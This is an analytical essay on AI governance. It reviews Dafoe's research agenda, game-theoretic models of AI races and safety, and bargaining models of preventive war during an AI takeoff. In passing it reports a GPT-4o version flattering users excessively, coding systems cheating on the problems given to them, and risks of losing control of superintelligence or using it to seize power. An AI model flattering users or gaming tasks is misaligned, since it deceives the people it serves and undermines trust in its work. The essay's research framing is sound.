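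Dafoe calls the questions on international security potentially the most important. They include when a government would take control of AI research or make it secret, whether an alliance could help the leader keep its lead, and whether a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is small. He finds it plausible that small margins make a race more dangerous, but he also cites a model in which the race is most intense when the competitors are far apart. The answer therefore depends on assumptions about what racers gain from an extra step.

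Dafoe conjectures that states are more likely to cooperate to avoid or end a race if both sides see large gains from a deal and already trust each other. They also need to agree on what counts as compliance, check it quickly, survive the other side's cheating and have little to gain from cheating themselves. He thought AI did badly on those last four conditions. He was more hopeful about the first two, because governments might see large gains from a deal if they came to fear an existential disaster, and because China and the West then got on fairly well compared with the parties to other arms races.

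The hope for trust had faded by the time Dafoe wrote *AI Governance*, a later chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. The chapter describes China and the West separating their supply chains and research, with the United States blocking Dutch exports of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China. By Dafoe's own criteria, a deal had become harder to reach, and the case for one now rested mainly on shared fear.

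### Ideal governance and the policy paper

The last cluster of questions is about what people would build if they could cooperate. It covers what values different societies share, how a powerful global institution can resist capture by a dictator without letting a majority oppress everyone else, and how to describe the benefits of cooperation so that rivals stop fighting over their shares. Dafoe urges the field to recruit scholars of political theory and constitutional design, who have long studied these questions. He also admits that this is the least developed part of the agenda.

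The main attempt to fill it was a paper he began with two colleagues in 2016. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) aims to give policy advice without choosing one political philosophy. Its method is a "vector field", named after the mathematical object that attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are political positions, and the arrows show how superintelligence should shift them. If someone now gives economic equality an emphasis of X, the special circumstances of a transition to superintelligence might justify a different emphasis, f(X). The paper looks for cases where f moves people with very different starting points in a similar direction.

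One such circumstance is extreme wealth. They calculate that the world economy would have to be 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017, or about six doublings, for 5% of its output to give everybody on Earth $40,000 a year. If superintelligence brought growth on that scale, even someone who cares only slightly about poverty should favour a guaranteed income, because it would cost so little. Another circumstance is shared danger. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear some of the risk from building it, so fairness requires that she also get some of the benefits.

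The method has a limit, which Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. If superintelligence affected every ideology in its own way, f would be no more than a lookup table. Their list of desirable policies is also hard to use. In the post *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader questions the paper's goal and how complete its list is.

IR scholars could raise a more serious objection. Bostrom and colleagues want someone to be able to stabilise the world if catastrophe would otherwise follow, and suggest that this might mean preferring a path that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage. Rivals could not reliably tell whether an actor seeking that advantage meant to stabilise the world or conquer it. Preparing to stabilise the world could therefore start the race that the rest of the agenda is meant to prevent.

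### Structural risk

The agenda briefly mentions "AI systemic risks", which can emerge from competition even when nobody misuses AI and no system malfunctions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, developed this into the idea of structural risk, which is harm that arises from how a technology changes incentives and relations between actors. Their example is the European railways of 1914, which worked as their designers intended. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn largely defensive decisions into a world war. Historians still argue about how much this mattered.

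Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the misuse, accident and structural perspectives by asking what would have to change to prevent the harm. Preventing misuse means changing a malicious person's motives or access, while preventing an accident means changing an engineer's care or skill. Someone taking the structural perspective assumes that changing one person's behaviour would often leave the risk much the same, because others face the same pressures. Similarly, asking why a slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the avalanche.

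AI and the structure around it affect each other. AI can alter the structure, for instance by helping one state track another's missile submarines. The second state might then escalate early in a crisis for fear of losing its deterrent, and the resulting war could involve no AI weapons. Structure can also make AI less safe. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They feared that an over-sensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

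The Uber case was an accident with structural causes, which shows why structural risk works poorly as a third category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post that builds on the original article, warns that a category defined by the importance of structural causes would have vague boundaries. Structural risk works better as a question to ask about any risk, which is roughly what Zwetsloot and Dafoe mean by calling it a perspective.

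Their assumption about individual behaviour also holds less well when there are fewer actors. A careful leader can change the outcome of a nuclear crisis between two states, while a careful firm with fifty competitors may change little. In a takeoff with only two or three serious contenders, individual decisions would matter more than the avalanche comparison suggests.

Still, the idea gave political scientists a clear claim to a place in the field. Policy discussions of AI risk had mostly drawn on engineers, ethicists and specialists in technologies such as biotechnology. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were arguing for their own profession, but they were right that social scientists and historians spend much of their careers studying bad outcomes that nobody wanted.

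### Three ways of looking at AI

In the handbook chapter, Dafoe tried to derive AI's effects from what is known about similar technologies. He looked at AI through three "lenses". One treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam engines and electricity, which improved many sectors once people had developed complementary inventions. These technologies brought growth, but also displaced workers, provoked resistance and became objects of rivalry between great powers.

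AI is an information technology, like writing and the telegraph. Low copying costs tend to favour a few large firms. They also make secrets hard to keep, and sometimes just knowing that something can be done helps a competitor do it sooner. A lead in AI therefore may not turn into lasting dominance, since the same technology can concentrate income and spread know-how.

Under the third and least familiar lens, Dafoe treats markets, bureaucracies, corporations and military staffs as intelligence technologies too, because they solve cognitive problems that no individual could. They can also escape the control of those they are supposed to serve, as Enron did when it used complex accounting to misrepresent its finances. Political scientists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on another's behalf but knows more and may have different aims. An AI agent might also be vastly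 more intelligent than its principal, who might not know what to ask. This lens lets scholars who study armies and ministries work on AI alignment, which the takeoff debate had mostly left to computer scientists.

The chapter also changes the list of risks, placing totalitarianism in a broader group with inequality and social turbulence, and the control of AI beside the old problem of controlling armies and companies. Dafoe now properly defends the concern about value erosion against the objection that centuries of competition have, on the whole, been good for human welfare. He replies that this may have been true only because industrial countries grew richer and stronger by having educated, free workers. If AI replaces those workers, competition could stop rewarding countries for treating them well. This is a good reply to anyone who simply extrapolates from the last two centuries, though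 it does not show that erosion is likely.

### What drew research and what the agenda missed

The slides for Dafoe's 2019 talk, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, give an early indication of which questions people took up. Under the technical landscape, he listed surveys of AI researchers, a study of the political effects of cryptography and a project on AI's strategic properties. Under politics, he listed surveys of the public, a report on malicious uses of AI, a history of attempts to control powerful technologies internationally and a project on the influence that the US government and AI companies have over each other. Under ideal governance, he listed only the paper with Bostrom and Flynn.

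He had also added a fourth heading, "policy", for turning long-term goals into near-term action. His example was the windfall clause, under which profits above a very high threshold, say a trillion dollars a year, would go to all of humanity.

Surveys, history and legal design have established methods, but there is no standard method for designing a world institution to govern superintelligence. When Dafoe presented his work at Yale, someone asked how he would be empirical about it, and he conceded that data on the future are hard to get. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he insisted that the question, not the method, should guide the research, and that people should look for their keys where they dropped them rather than under the lamp. The 2019 projects suggest that the available methods still influenced which questions were studied, although one centre's list from one year can't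 show what the whole field neglected.

Dafoe's own later comments are better evidence. In the handbook chapter, he writes that AI researchers were doing almost all the work on alignment and control, with little help from social scientists. He also calls for much more work on value erosion and on how AI could strengthen liberal institutions. A later post, *What we're missing*, argues that structural risks still get too little attention compared with misuse and misalignment.

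The agenda's largest gap is ordinary regulation. Dafoe discusses it mainly under public opinion, where he worries that a sudden public reaction could produce clumsy rules. The agenda has a section on ending an international race but none on how one government should test or license models that companies are already selling. GovAI later made regulation one of its main subjects.

He also misjudged part of the order in which AI capabilities would arrive, guessing that AI advisers able to help citizens take part in politics might require something close to AGI and so arrive late. Chatbots that can explain a bill or draft a letter to a legislator came early, so the agenda's questions about persuasion and political organisation became practical sooner than he expected.

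### The focus on extreme risks

Like the field's donors, the agenda is open to the objection that a concern with extreme dangers draws attention away from present harms. The 2018 agenda mentions algorithmic bias only in passing. The 2019 slides include it under a new heading on the politics of algorithms, and the handbook chapter discusses at length whether software that predicts reoffending treats black defendants fairly.

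Dafoe anticipated the objection in his preface, saying that the focus on extreme risks does not necessarily imply that extreme outcomes are likely or even that they are the most important risks. He gives several reasons for writing about risks rather than opportunities. Risks often need earlier attention, markets are less likely to deal with them, and many people dislike losses more than they like equal gains. But these reasons apply just as well to moderate risks. The only reason he gives for focusing on extreme risks is that his intended readers already did. He names the effective altruism community and his collaborating institutions among those readers. This unusually candid explanation supports the critics who say that a small community's priorities shaped the field.

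Dafoe had made a better argument in Boston, using the study of war. A handful of huge wars account for most of the deaths in war. If the statistical pattern holds beyond the recorded cases, most of the expected harm comes from wars that would kill a billion people or more, and no such war has ever happened. A researcher who studied only the common kinds of war would miss most of the problem. Dafoe then added future generations. A billion people living sustainably for a billion years would amount to 10,000 trillion lives, so even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction would be worth a great deal. He told the audience not to take the numbers too seriously. The argument also depends on research being able to reduce that chance, which records of past wars cannot establish.

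In the handbook chapter, Dafoe says that treating the two concerns as opposed is usually a mistake, because the same work often serves both. He recommends "scalable governance", meaning solutions to present problems that will still be useful for extreme ones. Liability rules for harm caused by AI systems might qualify. But researchers and money are limited, and a study of submarine tracking does not help someone wrongly refused bail by an algorithm. The case for assigning the next researcher to extreme risks was strongest in 2018, when Dafoe could fairly describe scholarly attention to the AI revolution as "negligible".

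## Models of racing and safety

Dafoe's 2018 agenda left open whether a race to build advanced AI becomes more dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. Researchers have mostly studied that question with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The Future of Humanity Institute produced an early model in 2013, and political scientists later changed several of its assumptions.

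### The 2013 model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability c uniformly at random between 0 and μ, then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

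A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Since safety runs only from 0 to 1, μ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. A weak team can often overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions when μ is small, but usually can't when μ is large.

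Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium under each of three states of knowledge. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

In the no-information case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to an equally safe rival adds s·e to its expected payoff, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/μ. Lower safety also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), which falls to zero once μ reaches en.

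**Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability, x. It would win without cutting safety further if all its rivals were weaker, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Balancing gain and cost as before gives s·e·(n − 1) = x·(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. That rate matters because stronger teams are also safer, so scores are closer together than capabilities and a small cut in safety overtakes more rivals. The solution is s = x/K, where K = en − e + 1, with safety capped at 1. The strongest team wins, and its capability averages nμ/(n + 1). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − nμ/((n + 1)K) if μ is at most K, and Kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) if μ is larger.

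**Public information.** Everyone knows everything, and only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of roughly s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore better only if s is above Δ/e, so the leader chooses safety of Δ/e, again capped at 1. The gap averages μ/(n + 1), which makes the probability of disaster 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is at most e. For larger μ, the cap on safety adds (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) to this expression.

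With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, teams with no information choose a safety level of 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 1/2. With private information, each team chooses a safety level of x/2, where x is its own capability. The stronger team's capability averages 2/3, so the winner's safety level averages 1/3 and the risk is 2/3. With public information, the gap between the teams' capabilities averages 1/3, and the risk is again 2/3. The table shows this case and two others, all at e = 1.

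| Teams | μ | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| 5 | 2 | 3/5 | 2/3 | 43/64 |

Doubling μ reduces the risk from two ignorant teams to 0. Adding three more teams then raises it to 3/5, because each team now wins only a fifth of the time and has less to lose by skimping on safety.

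### Why information raises the risk

A team that does not know how strong it is relative to the others has to choose one safety level for every position it might be in. It wins mostly when it happens to be strong, and in those cases cutting precautions adds danger without any benefit. A team that knows it is weak would rarely have won anyway, so it has little to lose by cutting precautions. Stronger teams know this and cut their own precautions to stay ahead.

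With public information, the danger is concentrated in close races, because a leader with a tiny lead must drop nearly all its precautions, even if both top teams are excellent. With private information, a winner takes very high risks only if it is weak, which means that every team was weak. As μ grows, the chance that every team is weak shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ, while the chance that the top two are close shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ.

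More openness can sometimes lower the risk in this model. For two teams with e = 1/2 and μ = 1/2, the risk is 1/2 with no information, 7/9 with private information and 2/3 with public information, so if the teams already know their own strength, revealing it lowers the risk. Adding competitors can also lower the risk. With private information, e = 1 and μ = 10, the risk is about 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five, since at least one of the five is likely to be strong and therefore careful.

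The result depends on some strong assumptions. The team with the highest score is certain to win, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. Teams choose once and cannot use what they learn to strike a deal, although Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy gets in the way of the trust a deal would need. Only the winner's precautions matter. The safest case also requires teams not to know how capable they are. That was a fair assumption in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build, but it fits 2026 poorly, since evaluators now regularly publish measurements of what the leading models can do. Private and public information are now the more relevant cases to compare, and the 2013 model gives no single answer about which is safer.

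### What political scientists changed

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the race. Each of two competing states has a performance level k, its capability minus its safety. The first state wins with probability exp(m·k₁)/(exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and almost always when m is 100. As m grows without limit, the model becomes a two-team version of the 2013 model.

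Risk generally rises with decisiveness, since cutting corners is pointless if it barely changes who wins. In an example with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness, m, is above about 6. Below that, luck matters enough that closely matched rivals gain too little from a small cut in safety to make one, while public information helps because states that are far apart can see the gap and compete less hard. The "curse" of information in the 2013 model therefore depends largely on the assumption that the slightest lead settles the race.

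The atomic bomb illustrates how decisiveness can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a weapon, and it invested heavily in the project. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues' calculations made this look very unlikely, but some worry remained at the first test in 1945.

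Emery-Xu and colleagues also fit four other cases to their model. In one, the US Air Force wrongly believed in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. In another, South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race. These cases are suggestive, but they mostly show governments spending more or moving faster, not choosing a lower s. Nobody has measured m for any of them.

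In another version of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, which fits AI better than it fits the bomb. Each state then controls only part of the total risk, so it has less reason to take precautions, and the race gets more dangerous as the loser's share of the risk grows. Several companies now release powerful AI models within months of one another, so it is hard to defend the assumption that only the winner can cause harm.

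*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) extended these models to races that unfold over time. States learn as they go, and can either deploy a technology now or wait until they know how to make it safer. A laggard holds back if it is far behind or doesn't much mind its rival winning. A fairly capable laggard that strongly opposes its rival winning will gamble, and in that case the shared risk falls if it catches up. The best answer so far to the question in Dafoe's agenda is therefore that the most dangerous gap may be a moderate one, where the laggard can still win but only by cutting corners on safety.

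The same group of researchers used the trade-off between safety and performance to ask whether better safety research makes the world safer. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, let users change the model's assumptions and see how the results change. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces the app with a scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to make AI safer and tell every company, yet a few years later the systems in use are as risky as before. One explanation is risk compensation. If a system becomes safer, a competitor may respond by deploying a more powerful and more dangerous one, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Safety research can still help in these models, but its benefit depends on how competitors react.

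Other papers model factors that a government could change. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study how the price of computing power affects what developers spend on safety. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager consider a bargain in which the leader shares some of its other discoveries in return for the laggard giving up a risky technology. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the prize for winning is high, it works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

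### The dispute over the term "arms race"

All these models assume there is a race. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that military competition in AI doesn't meet the usual definition of an arms race. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which is abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more comparable rivals, driven by their competition. Normal growth was 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while in an arms race it exceeded 10% and could reach 25%. An estimate for 2020 put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1% and called the contest an "adoption competition", won by whichever military organisation can make good use of the technology.

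He is right about the term, though a small share of the budget could still be growing very fast. Private companies do most of the spending on AI, and most of what they build isn't weapons. The race models can apply without an arms race in Wallace's sense, because they require a prize for finishing first and a way to go faster by being less careful, and a commercial contest can have both.

Scharre himself thinks the competition is dangerous. He describes it as a security dilemma and warns of a race to the bottom on safety. His example of cutting corners is the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Short of time, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. Ending a race would therefore remove only one of the reasons organisations skip tests.

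In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) make an objection that does threaten the models. They point out that AI competition, unlike a race, has no finish line. Competitors soon copy a new method, and the leading companies swap places within months. If that continues, a small lead wins very little. In the models, this means a smaller prize or low decisiveness, and therefore less reason to cut corners. The main exception they consider is AI that improves itself so quickly that the leader gains a permanent lead. They doubt this will happen, but people who expect a fast takeoff predict it, so the race models are most relevant to them.

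### Whether speed or ambiguity is the greater danger

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, considers how a race to AGI would affect stability. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which governments cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. Similar uncertainty about nuclear forces contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Reaching AGI sooner, with progress that others could observe, would shorten the dangerous period before AGI. AGI might then help governments foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, so fewer crises would start from a misunderstanding.

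Kreps defends racing only on the assumptions that governments and competing firms can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, and that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. The second assumption now looks doubtful, since even Erdil's relatively late median date of 2040 falls only at the early end of Kreps's range. The argument depends mostly on the first assumption, because a fast race in secret would leave governments just as confused and give them less time to find out the truth.

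Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues in the same volume that speed is itself the problem. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated in a safety policy that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. By 2025, outside testers typically got a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a finished model back for many months. Experience could explain some of this, since companies should get quicker at testing with practice, but Brundage replies that they would then also be fixing more of the known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and widely used coding systems sometimes cheated on the problems people gave them.

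These examples don't prove that competition caused the faults, and none of them was a catastrophe. Still, Brundage cites observed behaviour, while Kreps relies on an analogy and a forecast about what AGI could do. Kreps is mostly concerned with wars that start from miscalculation, and Brundage gives more weight to accidents, misuse and loss of control. Openness could reduce the risk of such wars while increasing the other risks. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, two rivals who discover that they are level in a decisive race respond by cutting safety. Publishing more test results would be more promising if governments could also stop companies from responding that way.

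### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) say the case for racing to build superintelligence rests on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational, want above all to survive, and understand what is at stake. They accept both assumptions and argue that a race would therefore be self-defeating.

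Their first reason is that a race could provoke a war. If superintelligence would leave a rival helpless, the rival has a strong motive to attack the project before it succeeds. The leader could avoid an attack in only three ways. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then they wouldn't be racing and there would be no need to beat them. It might hide the project, but huge data centres are hard to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race is very close and the leader has no spare time for safety.

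The second reason is the risk of losing control of the AI. A lead becomes decisive only if AI improves so abruptly that others can't keep up, and researchers would then have the least time to work out how to control it. The third is that whoever controls an AI able to defeat foreign armies could also use it to seize power at home, so an American project meant to protect democracy might end up destroying it.

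Advocates of racing often assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 each for mutual restraint, 2 each for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of racing turn the situation into a trust dilemma, in which each side races only if it expects the other to. Their payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 each for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

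These numbers are illustrative, and the argument depends on whether racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. A government that expects to win without a war and keep control of its AI might prefer racing alone. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which their own reasoning favours racing. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it, with equally bad results. The United States would therefore build it. To change that decision, an agreement would have to bring the risk from China below 10%, which is easier than eliminating it.

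Katzke and Futerman's argument works well against anyone confident that superintelligence would bring dominance, as some advocates of an American "Manhattan Project" are. It has less force against a government that simply wants to stay ahead in technology, and in 2024 they thought this was still the dominant view in American politics.

### Who is racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that an actor is racing to AGI if it makes its decisions about frontier AI mainly to get there before others. Such an actor avoids anything that would slow its own work and tries to slow its competitors. They did not think an AGI race, by that standard, was under way in 2025.

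The American government now meets the first half of the test fairly well. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls for removing barriers to innovation. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In the 2013 model's terms, he is recommending a lower s. The government has been less consistent about slowing its competitor. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, and has allowed Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions. A state that expected the winner of the race to dominate the loser would be unlikely to allow these sales.

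Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from light regulation. This conclusion rests largely on what Chinese leaders say and do in public, but a secret programme would be designed to stay hidden. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are also Rendall's co-authors, so the two papers are not independent.

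Companies most resemble the teams in the models. They compete to release first, they can see one another's results, and Brundage's evidence suggests that some of them have traded testing time for speed. Talk of a race could still lead governments to join it. Arbel and Tokson warn that such talk can itself create a security dilemma, and Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States already is. That belief would be enough reason to race even in a trust dilemma.

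## Why a sudden power shift could cause a preventive war

A government that expects to lose a race may start a preventive war, attacking the likely winner before it finishes. IR's standard explanation of such wars comes from the bargaining theory of war, which starts from the puzzle of why states fight at all.

### Why states fight when war is costly

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates the puzzle with two people dividing $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth $30 on average. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and the war would cost them cA and cB as shares of the stake, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB.

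Because war always causes losses, this range always exists. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides failed to find a deal in the range, or couldn't rely on one. It isn't enough to say that a state fought because it expected to gain, or because no world government stopped it.

Fearon gives three possible reasons. States may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to lie about it. They may face a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. Or the stake may be indivisible, like a throne that only one prince can occupy.

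### What a takeoff does to bargaining

Private information is hard to share when sharing it weakens its owner. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army, which kept its strength secret. Japan could have corrected them by explaining how it planned to win, but that would have made victory less likely.

A takeoff would probably make it even harder for states to judge each other's power. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellites can show how much data-centre capacity a rival has but not what algorithms it runs. Outsiders will know even less if companies keep their best models for internal use, although well-placed spies could help. Demonstrating a capability can also weaken it, because a state that proves it can break into its rival's networks shows the rival which flaws to fix.

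But better information doesn't always prevent war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in 1939. As British leaders learned more about Hitler's aims, they became more certain that they faced an adversary they would rather fight than satisfy. A government that learned exactly how far ahead its rival's AI was might likewise become more willing to attack. Delaney thinks openness about AI would probably make war less likely but acknowledges this risk.

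Rivals for a decisive strategic advantage would face a commitment problem, although the stake looks indivisible because they can't both dominate each other. Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains many wars, because states can usually add money or other issues to a deal, or take turns. Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell points out that if war would give one state the prize with probability p, a lottery with the same odds would give both sides the same chances and destroy nothing. But the loser would have no reason to respect the result, which makes an indivisible stake a commitment problem. Similarly, two governments could agree to share control of superintelligence, or the wealth it creates, but neither could be sure that whoever controlled the machines would keep to the agreement.

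Delaney considers this the main danger. States keep treaties partly because other countries may cut trade or military cooperation with a state that cheats. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore such punishment, so other states would have little reason to trust any promise it made before the takeoff.

In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it does not expect its rival to invade. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, which could break up the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia could have promised restraint, but Austria would have had no way to enforce the promise once Russia had grown stronger.

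### The condition for preventive war

Fearon's model shows how large a shift in power has to be before war becomes rational. A rising state, A, and a declining state, B, divide a stake worth 1 in every period. Each values a benefit in the next period at δ times the same benefit now, so with δ = 0.9, getting the whole stake in every period is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 10. If they fight, the winner keeps the whole stake for good. A's chance of winning is p₁ in the first period and rises to p₂ from the second period on. War also causes B a one-off loss of C.

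If B attacks at once, it can expect (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − C.

If B waits, A will use its new strength in the second period to demand as much as B will concede without a fight. That leaves B with what it could get by fighting then, which is (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − C. In the first period, A can offer at most all of that period's stake, so the best B can get by waiting is 1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − C].

B attacks if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and cancelling terms gives

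δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)².

A would gladly promise B more in later periods to avoid being attacked while it is weak. But B knows that A will have no reason to keep the promise once A is strong.

Suppose a takeoff raises A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9 in one period, with δ = 0.9. B then attacks if war would cost it less than 4, or 40% of the value of the entire stake. Once C is above 1, A takes everything from the second period on, so B gets at most 1 by waiting, against 5 − C by attacking. In the formula, the left side is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 and the right side is 0.01C, which puts the threshold at 31, over three times the entire stake. That is too high because the formula assumes that A can always demand more as war gets costlier for B, even when A is already taking everything.

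If the same shift comes in eight steps of 0.05, the left side is 0.9 × 0.55 − 0.5 = −0.005 at the first step and lower at each later one. Because it is always negative, B never attacks, however small its losses from war would be.

To avoid war, though, A must give up most of the stake until the shift is complete. If war would cause almost no losses, A can keep only 5% of the stake in the first period. Its share then rises by five percentage points a period, to 40% in the eighth, before jumping to 90%. A gradual takeoff gives A time to make these concessions, while a sudden one leaves a single period in which to compensate B for everything it is about to lose.

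The table shows what happens between these two cases, with A's chance of winning rising from 0.5 to 0.9 in equal steps.

| Number of steps | B attacks if war costs less than | As a share of the whole stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 40% |
| 4 | 4 | 40% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 22% |
| 6 | 1 | 10% |
| 7 | 0.14 | 1.4% |
| 8 | B never attacks | – |

If each period is a year, a four-year takeoff is as dangerous as an overnight one, and most of the danger disappears if the takeoff lasts seven or eight years. B never attacks if A's chance of winning grows by no more than a factor of 1/δ per period, which is growth of about 11% when δ is 0.9. The exact number of years means little because it depends on how patient B is. A more patient state has more to lose, so when δ is 0.95, the takeoff has to last at least sixteen periods to ensure that B never attacks.

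The total change in power is the same in every row of the table, and only the pace differs, which is why takeoff speed matters so much to IR scholars. Powell found the same pattern in models of coups, civil wars and preventive wars. In all of them, bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting.

The danger depends on how the model treats the damage from war. In Powell's version, war destroys a fraction of the stake and the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps more of what is saved by avoiding war. The jump from 0.5 to 0.9 causes war only if fighting would destroy less than about 24% of the stake. Nuclear retaliation could destroy far more than that, so in either version attacking a nuclear power makes sense only if the attacker expects to avoid retaliation.

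### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that a war settles everything for good. A strike on data centres might only delay a rival, which would make it worth much less. In the worked example, B would accept losses of up to 4 in a war that settled the matter. A strike that delayed the shift by two periods would be worth losses of at most 1.7, even if B had the whole stake in the meantime. A limited strike could also bring much smaller losses than a war. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a state might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons in the hope of keeping the conflict small.

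The model also assumes that power shifts on its own, but in practice states often bargain over the things that make them powerful. The usual example is Israel and its neighbours bargaining over the Golan Heights, and advanced chips may be another. Such a concession weakens the state that makes it and invites further demands. Powell shows that a series of small concessions need not end in war. If war would destroy a fraction d of the stake, war is certain only if a single concession raises the rival's chance of winning by at least d/(1 − d), which is 25 percentage points when war would destroy a fifth of the stake. Selling chips to a rival would shift power that much only if AI progress were very discontinuous, for example if the extra computing power set off an intelligence explosion.

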